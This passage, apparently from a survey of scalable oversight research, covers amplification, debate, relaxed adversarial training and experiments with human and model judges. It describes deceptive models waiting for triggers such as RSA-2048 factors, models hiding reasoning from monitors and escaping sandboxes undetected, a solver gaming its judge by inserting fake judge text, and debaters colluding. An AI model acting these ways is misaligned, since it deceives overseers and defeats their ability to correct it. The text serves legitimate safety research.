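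| Approval-based amplification | H, who can ask M for suggestions | M gives answers that H prefers after consulting M | One step | No, although two answers compete |
| Amplification with an adversarial questioner | The questioner | The answerer copies the checker's answers; the questioner exposes inconsistencies | One step | Yes, the questioner |
| Recursive reward modelling | H, who assigns evaluation tasks to assistants | Each agent earns high scores from a reward model | The whole task | Not in the basic version |
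| Critique models | The critic, which picks the flaws to report | The critic copies human criticisms or earns high ratings for its own | One step | Usually not |
| Debate | The debaters | Each debater wins | The whole exchange | Yes, both debaters |
| Debate with human statements | The debaters | Each debater wins and copies human statements | Both | Yes, both debaters |
| Debate with new debaters each turn | The debaters | Each debater makes a better statement than its opponent | One step | Yes, every debater |
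| Debate with a judge who consults a model | The debaters, with extra questions from the judge | Each debater wins; the consulted model answers accurately | The whole exchange, for the debaters | Yes, both debaters |
| Market making | Adv | M predicts H's final belief; Adv changes M's prediction | One step, though M's target is H's belief after the whole exchange | Yes, Adv |

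## Combining both training signals: debates between human-and-model teams

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) keeps the training signals of both methods, whereas market making, critics and the other mixtures each change part of one or the other. Each debater is a copy of Amp(M), a human who consults the model M. M receives a reward based on who wins the debate, and it also learns to imitate the arguments that the human-and-model teams write.

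Hubinger wanted a reward because M can never copy its target exactly, and a copying loss does not weight errors by how much they matter. He took the reward from debate because two teams can debate almost any question, whereas most RL needs an environment such as a game.

### One round of training

As before, D is the distribution of training questions and M̄ is a slowly updated copy of M. S is the history of the debate so far. Each round has six steps:

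1. The system draws a question Q from D and sets t = 0.
2. A team, Amp(M̄), writes argₜ, the next argument it would give on Q in view of S. The argument includes the answer that the team thinks is right.
3. The system adds argₜ to S, along with a record of how the team produced it. The record is detailed enough for someone to examine the model's internal workings afterwards.
4. Amp(M̄) decides whether argₜ is a sufficient answer to Q. If it is not, t increases by one and the debate returns to step 2.
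5. Once an answer is sufficient, Amp(M̄) decides whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments helped more.
6. M trains on the reward, the supervised loss and a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

The same kind of team therefore argues both sides, ends the debate and judges it. The model can replace the human at some of these steps to save time.

Suppose the winning side earns 1 and the losing side −1. For the arguments, the supervised loss is

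Σₜ d(M(qₜ), argₜ),

where qₜ is the request that produced argₜ and d is a distance between two pieces of text.

The holiday question shows what M learns from this. H asks the model how long a new passport takes, and it answers six weeks. H writes arg₀, which recommends Alaska because a passport would arrive too late for a trip abroad. In step 4, H has doubts and lets the debate continue. The other team reads arg₀ and asks the model whether there is a faster service. The model answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks, so this team writes arg₁, which recommends Bali. H now considers the question answered and names the odd-numbered side the winner.

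Hubinger treats M's replies to H as actions, rewarded according to how well H does with them, so "six weeks" earns −1 and "two weeks" earns 1. The supervised loss applies to whole arguments. It trains M, working alone, to write something close to arg₀ when the history is empty and something close to arg₁ when the history contains arg₀.

M thus learns to copy the Alaska argument even though it lost. The reward corrects this indirectly, by making M more likely to mention the expedited service when H first asks about passports. The first team then starts to recommend Bali, and M copies that instead. RL improves the team's answers, which M then learns by imitation.

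Hubinger lists three ways to combine the two signals:

- Add them together, with a weight that sets how much each one counts.
- Maximise the reward while keeping the supervised loss below a limit. Constrained policy optimisation, an existing RL algorithm, can do this.
- Make the supervised loss part of the reward.

With a weight, M can drift any distance from the team's answers if that wins enough debates. A limit prevents this, although M may still drift all the way to the limit. Putting the loss into the reward slows learning, because M receives a single number instead of a signal about which words to change. But it also lets the designer use measures of distance that ordinary supervised training can't, such as a person's judgment of how similar two recommendations are.

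### Moving between amplification and debate

The designer can change the weights during training, which Hubinger calls annealing. If the weight on the reward falls to zero, M then trains only to copy Amp(M), and a perfect model would reproduce HCH. If the weight on the supervised loss falls to zero, M then trains only on the debate reward. Hubinger would usually phase out the reward, because researchers understand HCH better than they understand whatever strategy wins debates.

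Fading out the reward works only if the skills that win debates also help M imitate HCH. Otherwise M will lose those skills in the last part of training. Hubinger thinks debate is a good candidate for this, since arguing before a person and imitating a person require similar abilities.

This plan adds a reward because real models copy imperfectly, then removes it because a perfect copy would be HCH. But a real model is still imperfect at the end of training, and without the reward, nothing in its training distinguishes the errors that matter from those that don't. Keeping the reward and limiting the distance from HCH avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the designer measures distance.

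The length of the debate also determines whether the method is closer to pure supervised amplification or pure debate. If every debate stops after arg₀, there is no opponent, the reward is the same whatever M does, and M learns only by copying. The longer debates continue, the more the method resembles pure debate. Hubinger likes this because it needs no adjustment. Debates stop at once when amplification gives good answers, and an opponent joins in when it doesn't.

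That depends on H noticing that an answer is bad. In ordinary debate, the judge keeps listening even when they feel sure, but under Hubinger's rule, an H who found the passport argument convincing would stop at Alaska. There would then be no further debate in the cases where H is confidently wrong. A designer could reduce this risk by continuing a random share of debates after H is satisfied. A weak model might also never help H reach an answer that H accepts, in which case, as one commenter pointed out, the debate would never end.

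### When the human changes the advice

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. The case for debate relies on self-play approaching an honest equilibrium, but in this proposal humans write the arguments, and they do not behave like players in a zero-sum game.

One could treat H as a fixed rule that turns M's advice into an argument, and let the models compete through that rule. Shah used rock-paper-scissors to show that this changes what M should say. Suppose M advises a player who follows any advice to play rock or scissors, but who plays rock a third of the time when M recommends paper. If M recommends rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the player's actual choices are:

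- rock: r + p/3
- paper: 2p/3
- scissors: s

An unbeatable player chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Setting 2p/3 = 1/3 gives p = 1/2. Then r = 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, and s = 1/3. M should therefore recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%.

| M's advice (rock, paper, scissors) | What the player does |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 44%, 22%, 33% |
| 17%, 50%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
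| 44%, 22%, 33% | 52%, 15%, 33% |

The top row shows M's advice if it recommends what it would do itself. An opponent could exploit this advice by playing paper more often. The middle row is the best advice, and M has to distort its recommendations to compensate for the player's bias. In a debate, this could mean overstating a point that H tends to underrate.

Shah also noticed that the supervised loss pushes M in the opposite direction, because it trains M to match what the player does. If M starts by recommending each move equally often and copies the result, it will next give the advice in the bottom row. Each further round of copying cuts how often M recommends paper by another third, until M recommends rock two thirds of the time and never recommends paper. M then matches the team, so M = Amp(M), but the team plays badly.

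Shah suggested a possible answer himself. If we trust H enough to use amplification at all, H with M's help should do better than M alone, so H should not make good advice worse. Hubinger said this was roughly his view. He wanted the method to end in amplification anyway, so he was not very worried about the debate equilibrium shifting. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in most cases, which would restore the usual equilibrium for a designer who preferred to end in debate.

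The last part of the answer does not cover Shah's example, where M and Amp(M) become the same only by giving up paper. The assumption that H improves on M can also fail in practice. In the rating experiment by Shi and colleagues, people with Sonnet's help did slightly worse than Sonnet alone. Hubinger's method needs an H who at least passes on good advice, and a designer would have to test whether H does.

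### Whether the reward teaches debating

Another commenter doubted that M would learn to debate. If the judge can recognise the right answer, M earns a reward for giving it on either side, whether or not it responds to the opponent. The commenter expected M to treat the history more like working notes, which each team reads and extends until the debate can end.

This would do little harm when the first answer is right, but exposing a wrong answer that looks right takes a team that searches for flaws. The reward favours such a team, because the odd-numbered side wins if it shows that arg₀ is mistaken, but M still has to learn to search for flaws by trial and error. Training doesn't guarantee this even in debates between models alone. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the company's earlier debate models had trouble engaging with their opponents. More recently, Kenton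 and colleagues found that adding an opponent made a model in training less likely to fool its judge, so a model can learn something useful from the reward when the rules assign one side to criticise.

### A penalty for rare catastrophes

Both signals mainly measure how M does on typical questions, and they provide little information about rare questions on which M would do something disastrous. Hubinger's third training term is meant to cover those rare questions. It comes from *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the same post that placed pure supervised amplification and debate on one scale in a footnote.

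The post develops Christiano's idea of separating acceptable behaviour from good performance. A model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average should be good enough, and always behaving acceptably should not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake about the cost of a bridge or a blank answer is acceptable, but deliberately hiding that the bridge is unsafe is not.

Ordinary testing gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose M behaves acceptably on n questions in training and then answers m similar questions for users. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer is

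m / (m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable answers, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 questions and 50% for the next million.

A deceptive model is a harder case because it may wait for a sign that training is over. It could behave well until a question mentions the year 2030, or until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which no trainer could have shown it because they were unknown during training.

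Adversarial training normally uses a second system, the adversary, to find inputs that make a model misbehave, and then trains the model to behave well on them. Here the adversary can't construct such an input, so Christiano proposed relaxing its task so that it only has to describe one, for example as "a question that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, α.

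In the simplest version, H consults M to find the α on which M is most likely to behave unacceptably. H then consults M again to judge whether M really would, and training penalises M if the answer is yes. But some descriptions are unfair, such as one that assumes M has already gone wrong. Hubinger therefore makes the penalty depend on how likely the situation is:

penalty = P(α) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α).

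Amp(M) estimates both probabilities for the questions M will receive in use. Suppose 2% of them name a certain contractor, and M would hide that contractor's safety record half the time. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If another situation would make M misbehave every time but comes up once in a million questions, its penalty is only 0.0001%, so the adversary scores higher by reporting the contractor. The product cannot exceed M's total chance of misbehaving, and it equals that total if α covers every case.

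Later researchers removed the need for the description. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's internal state directly until the model behaves harmfully, and training then restores a safe response. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites Hubinger's post. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this can expose a weakness without an input that triggers it. Most such methods look for one harmful behaviour at a time, but the method in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) searches for several different ones in each step. However, an altered internal state may not match any situation the model could meet, and somebody still has to decide what counts as harmful. In Hubinger's version, the amplified overseer judges both whether the model could meet the situation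 and whether the behaviour is harmful.

### Training on the inspection

A developer could instead have Amp(M) inspect M from time to time without using the results in training. Hubinger worries that M might become deceptive between inspections and then hide it. A penalty during training discourages deception from the start.

Under the penalty, M may learn to pass the inspection without becoming safer, for instance by making its internal workings harder to read. Hubinger thinks this is a more manageable problem than active deception, because the inspection only has to work before M becomes deceptive. He hopes to make it easier by inspecting for short-sightedness instead of looking for deception directly.

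### An overseer that contains the model it checks

Amp(M) finds the dangerous situations, estimates how likely they are and judges what M would do in them. If M is deceptive, it could mislead H about all three. The recursion problem, as Hubinger calls it, is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable when M is not.

Part of his answer is to keep people involved, particularly early in training, and to let H consult an older version of the model that the developers already trust. Suppose a new version needs at least 1,025 training steps before it could deceive a person who consults the old one. The developers can then inspect the new version after 1,024 steps. If they find a problem, they inspect the version halfway back, then halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten of these further inspections lead them to the step where the problem began, provided it persisted once it appeared,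 and they retrain from just before it. The plan's weakness is that nobody knows how many steps are safe.

A separate model can do some of the overseeing. In another of Hubinger's proposals, an agent called π learns by RL while M learns to copy Amp(M) and to tell H what H needs to predict π's actions. Amp(M) inspects π for signs of danger, and the developers discard π after training and use only M. H no longer relies on π for information about π, but Amp(M) still has to oversee M. A capable π might also do damage before the developers discard it, or choose its actions to influence what M learns.

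Even a trustworthy overseer may not be able to correct a bad model. Hubinger calls this the oversight problem and lists four conditions for solving it:

- When Amp(M) estimates that M's chance of unacceptable behaviour is below some small limit, the true chance is below it too.
- For any model above the limit, some description of a situation would convince Amp(M) of the danger.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
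- Training can find a good model that Amp(M) is confident is below the limit.

If Amp(M) distrusts anything it can't understand, a bad model can't pass just by being obscure. But Amp(M) will also reject good models that nobody understands, so Hubinger considers the last condition the most important. It requires a model that is capable and safe, and readable enough for Amp(M) to see that it is safe. Amp(M) would need more knowledge of M's internal workings than M has.

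### What imitation and debate add to inspection

Imitation doesn't reward M for misleading the inspector, and short-sightedness fits M's training signal. Because H consults the model that produced M's latest targets, the overseer is at least as capable as those targets. M may still be more capable than the overseer because, as Hubinger notes, it can find a more compact way to do the same work, which it must do anyway for the method to be practical.

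Debate gives the debaters a reason to look for problems. In one version that Hubinger describes, each debater has interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and can win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is deceptive. With cross-examination, a debater can inspect its opponent as it was at any earlier point in the debate. In the combined method, the record from step 3 lets a human-and-model team do this inspection.

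He sees two difficulties. First, he assumes that one debater may have to defend the second-best answer, and so argue for something it doesn't believe. The inspection must allow this kind of deception while ruling out the dangerous kind. Second, the debaters have to learn how to use the tools, what to look for, and that finding it wins debates. To learn from examples of deception, they would need deceptive models to practise on, which the developers are trying not to create.

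Using copies of one model as both debaters also brings back the recursion problem. If both care more about a shared long-term aim than about winning, neither may report the other.

As with approval-based amplification, adding the debate reward trains M to explain things to H but also gives it an incentive to trick H. The reward depends on the whole debate, so M may learn to plan several arguments ahead, which makes it harder to confirm that M is short-sighted.

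### How readable current models are

The easiest way to see how a model reached an answer is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over this text. That was reassuring, because a model with little control over its written reasoning can't easily hide a plan in it.

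By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A monitor here is usually another AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

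凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

This matters especially for amplification, because M learns to answer without the sub-questions and so writes down less and less of its work. H can ask M the sub-questions again, but M's replies may not reflect how it reached the answer.

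AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without an explicit instruction.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's unwritten reasoning, while RL and training on model-written text can increase its control over its written reasoning. Hubinger's combined method uses both RL and text that a model helped to write. OpenAI did not study that method, but the results are a reason to check readability throughout training instead of assuming that it will last.

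In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 explains that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and that it refused to try in 64% of the runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

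Developers may be able to recover some readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. This helped all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't practise fooling one, which avoids a danger of Hubinger's penalty. But reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing the model's motive for giving it.

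Hubinger's conditions require tools that read the model's internal activity directly. Developers have begun to use simple ones, such as linear probes, which check that activity for a particular pattern. More advanced tools are still experimental and can't yet make up for what overseers lose when models stop writing down their reasoning.

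## What experiments with human and model judges show

Some experiments measure whether a person or a weak model judges more accurately with help. Others train a model on the resulting verdicts and measure whether the model improves. Good results in the first kind of experiment don't guarantee good results in the second, because training pushes a model towards answers that its overseer still wrongly approves.

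### People who question a model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but is less reliable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good answers from the model without expert help. The researchers use experts or an answer key only at the end, to measure how well the participants did.

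The participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other group worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. This group had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

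| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person with the model scored about ten points higher than the best use of the model alone. Amplification depends on this kind of advantage.

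Nobody told the participants how to question the model, but some of their methods resembled the delegation that Christiano and colleagues describe. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question. Some turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat in between, which is much like asking independent copies of the model. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. They came to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning.

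Participants also became overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a plausible false claim because they knew too little about the subject to question it.

The experiment was small and somewhat favourable to the method. Bowman and colleagues left out the best unassisted participant in each group of five, because those two people beat the model and so did not fit the design. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which methods worked, but a real overseer would not have this feedback. The team tested only one consultation. They suggested training the model on the improved answers as a next step but did not do so, which left out the loop that would turn consultation into supervised amplification.

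Later work suggests that the form of the help matters a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are accurate. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individuals working alone averaged 75.1%.

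The fact-checker was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different parts of the fact-checker's work to separate groups of people. These were the results on the 280 difficult sentences:

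- People who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% and 61.5%).
- People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.
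- People who saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, did about the same as people without help in both cases. Jain and colleagues suspect that they ignored the arguments.

Combining the fact-checker with people who saw only the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%. This fits the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which people with help were worse at catching the model's errors. A verdict encourages people to agree rather than check for themselves, as they can with a quotation.

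When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, people working alone averaged 82.7% on the full set. Even evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, reduced it. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore have to test it again as the raters improve.

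### Models that divide their own tasks

Amplification also needs a way to find useful sub-questions. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program did this perfectly. Bowman's participants did it informally, for questions that take a few minutes. In recent work on language models, a model usually does it, and the aim is to make that model more capable.

The method in *D-CORE* (2026) comes fairly close to the amplification loop. It trains models to carry out tasks that involve several software tools:

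1. The model splits a task into subtasks.
2. It works out the reasoning for each subtask.
3. The system joins the pieces into one long solution.
4. Supervised training teaches the same model to produce solutions of this kind.
5. RL then improves the model further.

As in amplification, a model learns from work that it did in smaller pieces, without a stronger teacher. Unlike in amplification, no person chooses the subtasks, and the model learns to write out how it divides the task instead of only the answer.

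The more important difference is that the model in *D-CORE* sees a reference solution while it divides the task. *D-CORE* describes these references as the most critical factor in getting good divisions. An overseer who needs amplification has no reference solution, so success with this method would not show that a model can divide a question nobody knows how to answer.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write sub-questions without solving them, then gives another model the original question and the whole list. The second model therefore sees the whole task, unlike a separate copy that receives only one sub-question. It can use the list as a plan, but it can also adjust its answer to a sub-question to fit the conclusion it expects.

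Both methods concern how well a model solves problems. Neither tests whether a person would notice a false sub-answer, which an overseer has to do.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The first debate experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue about QuALITY stories in one-turn and two-turn debates, but this did not make human judges significantly more accurate.

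Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with judges who could not read the story and relied on passages that the debaters quoted. Skilled human debaters helped the judges, but GPT-4 debaters did not. Judges did worse with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time than with human debaters. Zhang and colleagues recount that many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

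Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between language models also helped both human and model judges on QuALITY. But the judges' main handicap in these experiments was artificial, because the experimenters hid the story from them and the debaters supplied parts of it. A superhuman model's advantage over its overseer will probably include better reasoning as well as extra information.

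Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind separated these two advantages in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study of nine tasks with 128 questions each. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

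When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest answered more accurately with a debate than without one. But judges were even more accurate when they read the article themselves.

When nothing was hidden, the results for text questions depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
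| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped them a little or not at all. Extra rounds did not help, and neither did picking the most persuasive of four drafts for each statement. Judges tended to do worse when asked to reason in writing before giving a verdict, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

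Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a false answer. The team therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A judge who heard only that model tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge was somewhat less accurate when the model was right but caught many more of its mistakes. If those verdicts were used as rewards, debate would be less likely than consultancy to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

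Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues question whether a judge's accuracy is the right measure. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. This judge would score over 90% on school mathematics, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer that often, but would provide no oversight. Their benchmark therefore measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth.

With p₁ and p₀ again standing for the judge's probability for a true answer and for a false one, their published scores equal 2(p₁ − p₀). Halving the scores gives the average gap:

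| What the judge hears | Gap between a true and a false answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 percentage points |
| One argument | 61 |
| A consultant it can question | 14–18 |
| A debate | 68–71 |

Debate beat no help by 7 to 9 points, a much smaller margin than its advantage over consultancy. A study that compares debate only with consultancy can therefore make debate look far more useful than it is.

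### Prior beliefs and human judges

Judges often have an opinion before a debate starts, so a correct verdict may only reflect what they already knew. Carro and colleagues recorded those opinions first and found that human judges were 41.3% correct before the debate and 57.6% correct after it. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the benefit extends to them.

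Results for model judges varied more. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. These models started out knowing far more about the questions than the people did, so debate had less room to help. Model judges are cheap and convenient, but these results give some reason to doubt that they can substitute for human judges.

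### When a critic helps a weak judge

By 2026, stronger models let researchers ask more precisely when debate helps a judge who sees everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer the rule behind coloured grids. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution. Another copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged the solution.

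In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never had to argue for something it thought was false.

The team measured judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, right and wrong, this takes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the answers that the judge correctly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there and FN those it missed. The score is the average of the two F1 values. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 82% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%. The measure penalises a judge who never rejects anything.

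| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

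(The last column covers only cases in which the judge reached the right verdict.)

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the last two. In every pair, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for a gain.

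*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming problem in which a critic helped the judge reject an incorrect program. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

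In another case, the critic correctly said that the program failed when n was zero, but the judge ignored it. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain. The table looked like a check, but the judge had written it without reading the code.

When debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, since a false acceptance rewards bad work. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

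The two conditions explain these results well, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The results also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain in the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original instructions had made the judge worse at assessing solutions without a critic.

The rules of the debate can reverse the effect. In a separate set of experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had both GPT-5 debaters propose a solution. On one set of problems, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments, 39% when each model defended its own solution separately, and 90% after a debate. Most of the damage came from rounds in which both solutions were wrong; the judge was right in only 11% of these. A debater that defends its own wrong answer has less reason to explain why both answers are wrong, whereas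 a critic with no solution of its own can reject the one proposed.

### From helping a judge to training a model

These experiments all use models that nobody had trained to debate. Training could make their arguments more informative or more misleading.

An early training scheme, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trains both the judge and the debaters on questions whose answers the researchers know. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained a Llama model to win debates about QuALITY and found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. According to the FAR AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

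But this experiment assigned each debater a side, which was wrong half the time, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose the true answer. For an overseer who wants a more honest model, how well the debaters choose matters more than the judge's score.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training to study the choice directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the best of n random attempts. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the one with rank r is chosen with probability

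(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For the top solution out of 50, this rises from 2% when n = 1 to about 18% when n = 10. Larger values of n simulate stronger training pressure. The method is still expensive, at about $500 per problem for the debaters alone.

When the judge evaluated solutions without a critic, more pressure could make the solutions more convincing and less accurate. On one coding benchmark, adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematics. Letting the critic choose its best attempts made no clear difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough, at least for the 28 problems in the main analysis and the amount of pressure tested.

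In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used RL to train a mathematics solver and a critic. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team did not use the correct answers to set these rewards, but did use them to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

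| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. The difference of two points is small. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic as training continued, whereas without one it fell even though the reward kept rising. A developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than its peak accuracy suggests.

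The solver without a critic learned some blatant tricks. It inserted fake text from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented these tricks, but the critic learned to routinely object to ambiguous wording, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution.

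The team also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Early in training, it sometimes did so and revealed that the errors were deliberate by mentioning the instruction. Later, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. This shows that the reward can outweigh a prompt, but a reward-seeking model would behave the same way, so the result is little evidence of which goals the model learned.

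Two simpler ideas failed. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, the solver exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw only one. This procedure resembles the usual form of approval-based amplification, in which H would also ask sub-questions before choosing. The experiment therefore shows a danger of choosing between answers unaided, but not whether consultation would remove it. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps also made matters worse.

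Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result. Arcadia Alignment suggests this may be because choosing the best of ten attempts applies much less pressure than a full training run, so the solver never gets good enough to beat an ordinary critic.

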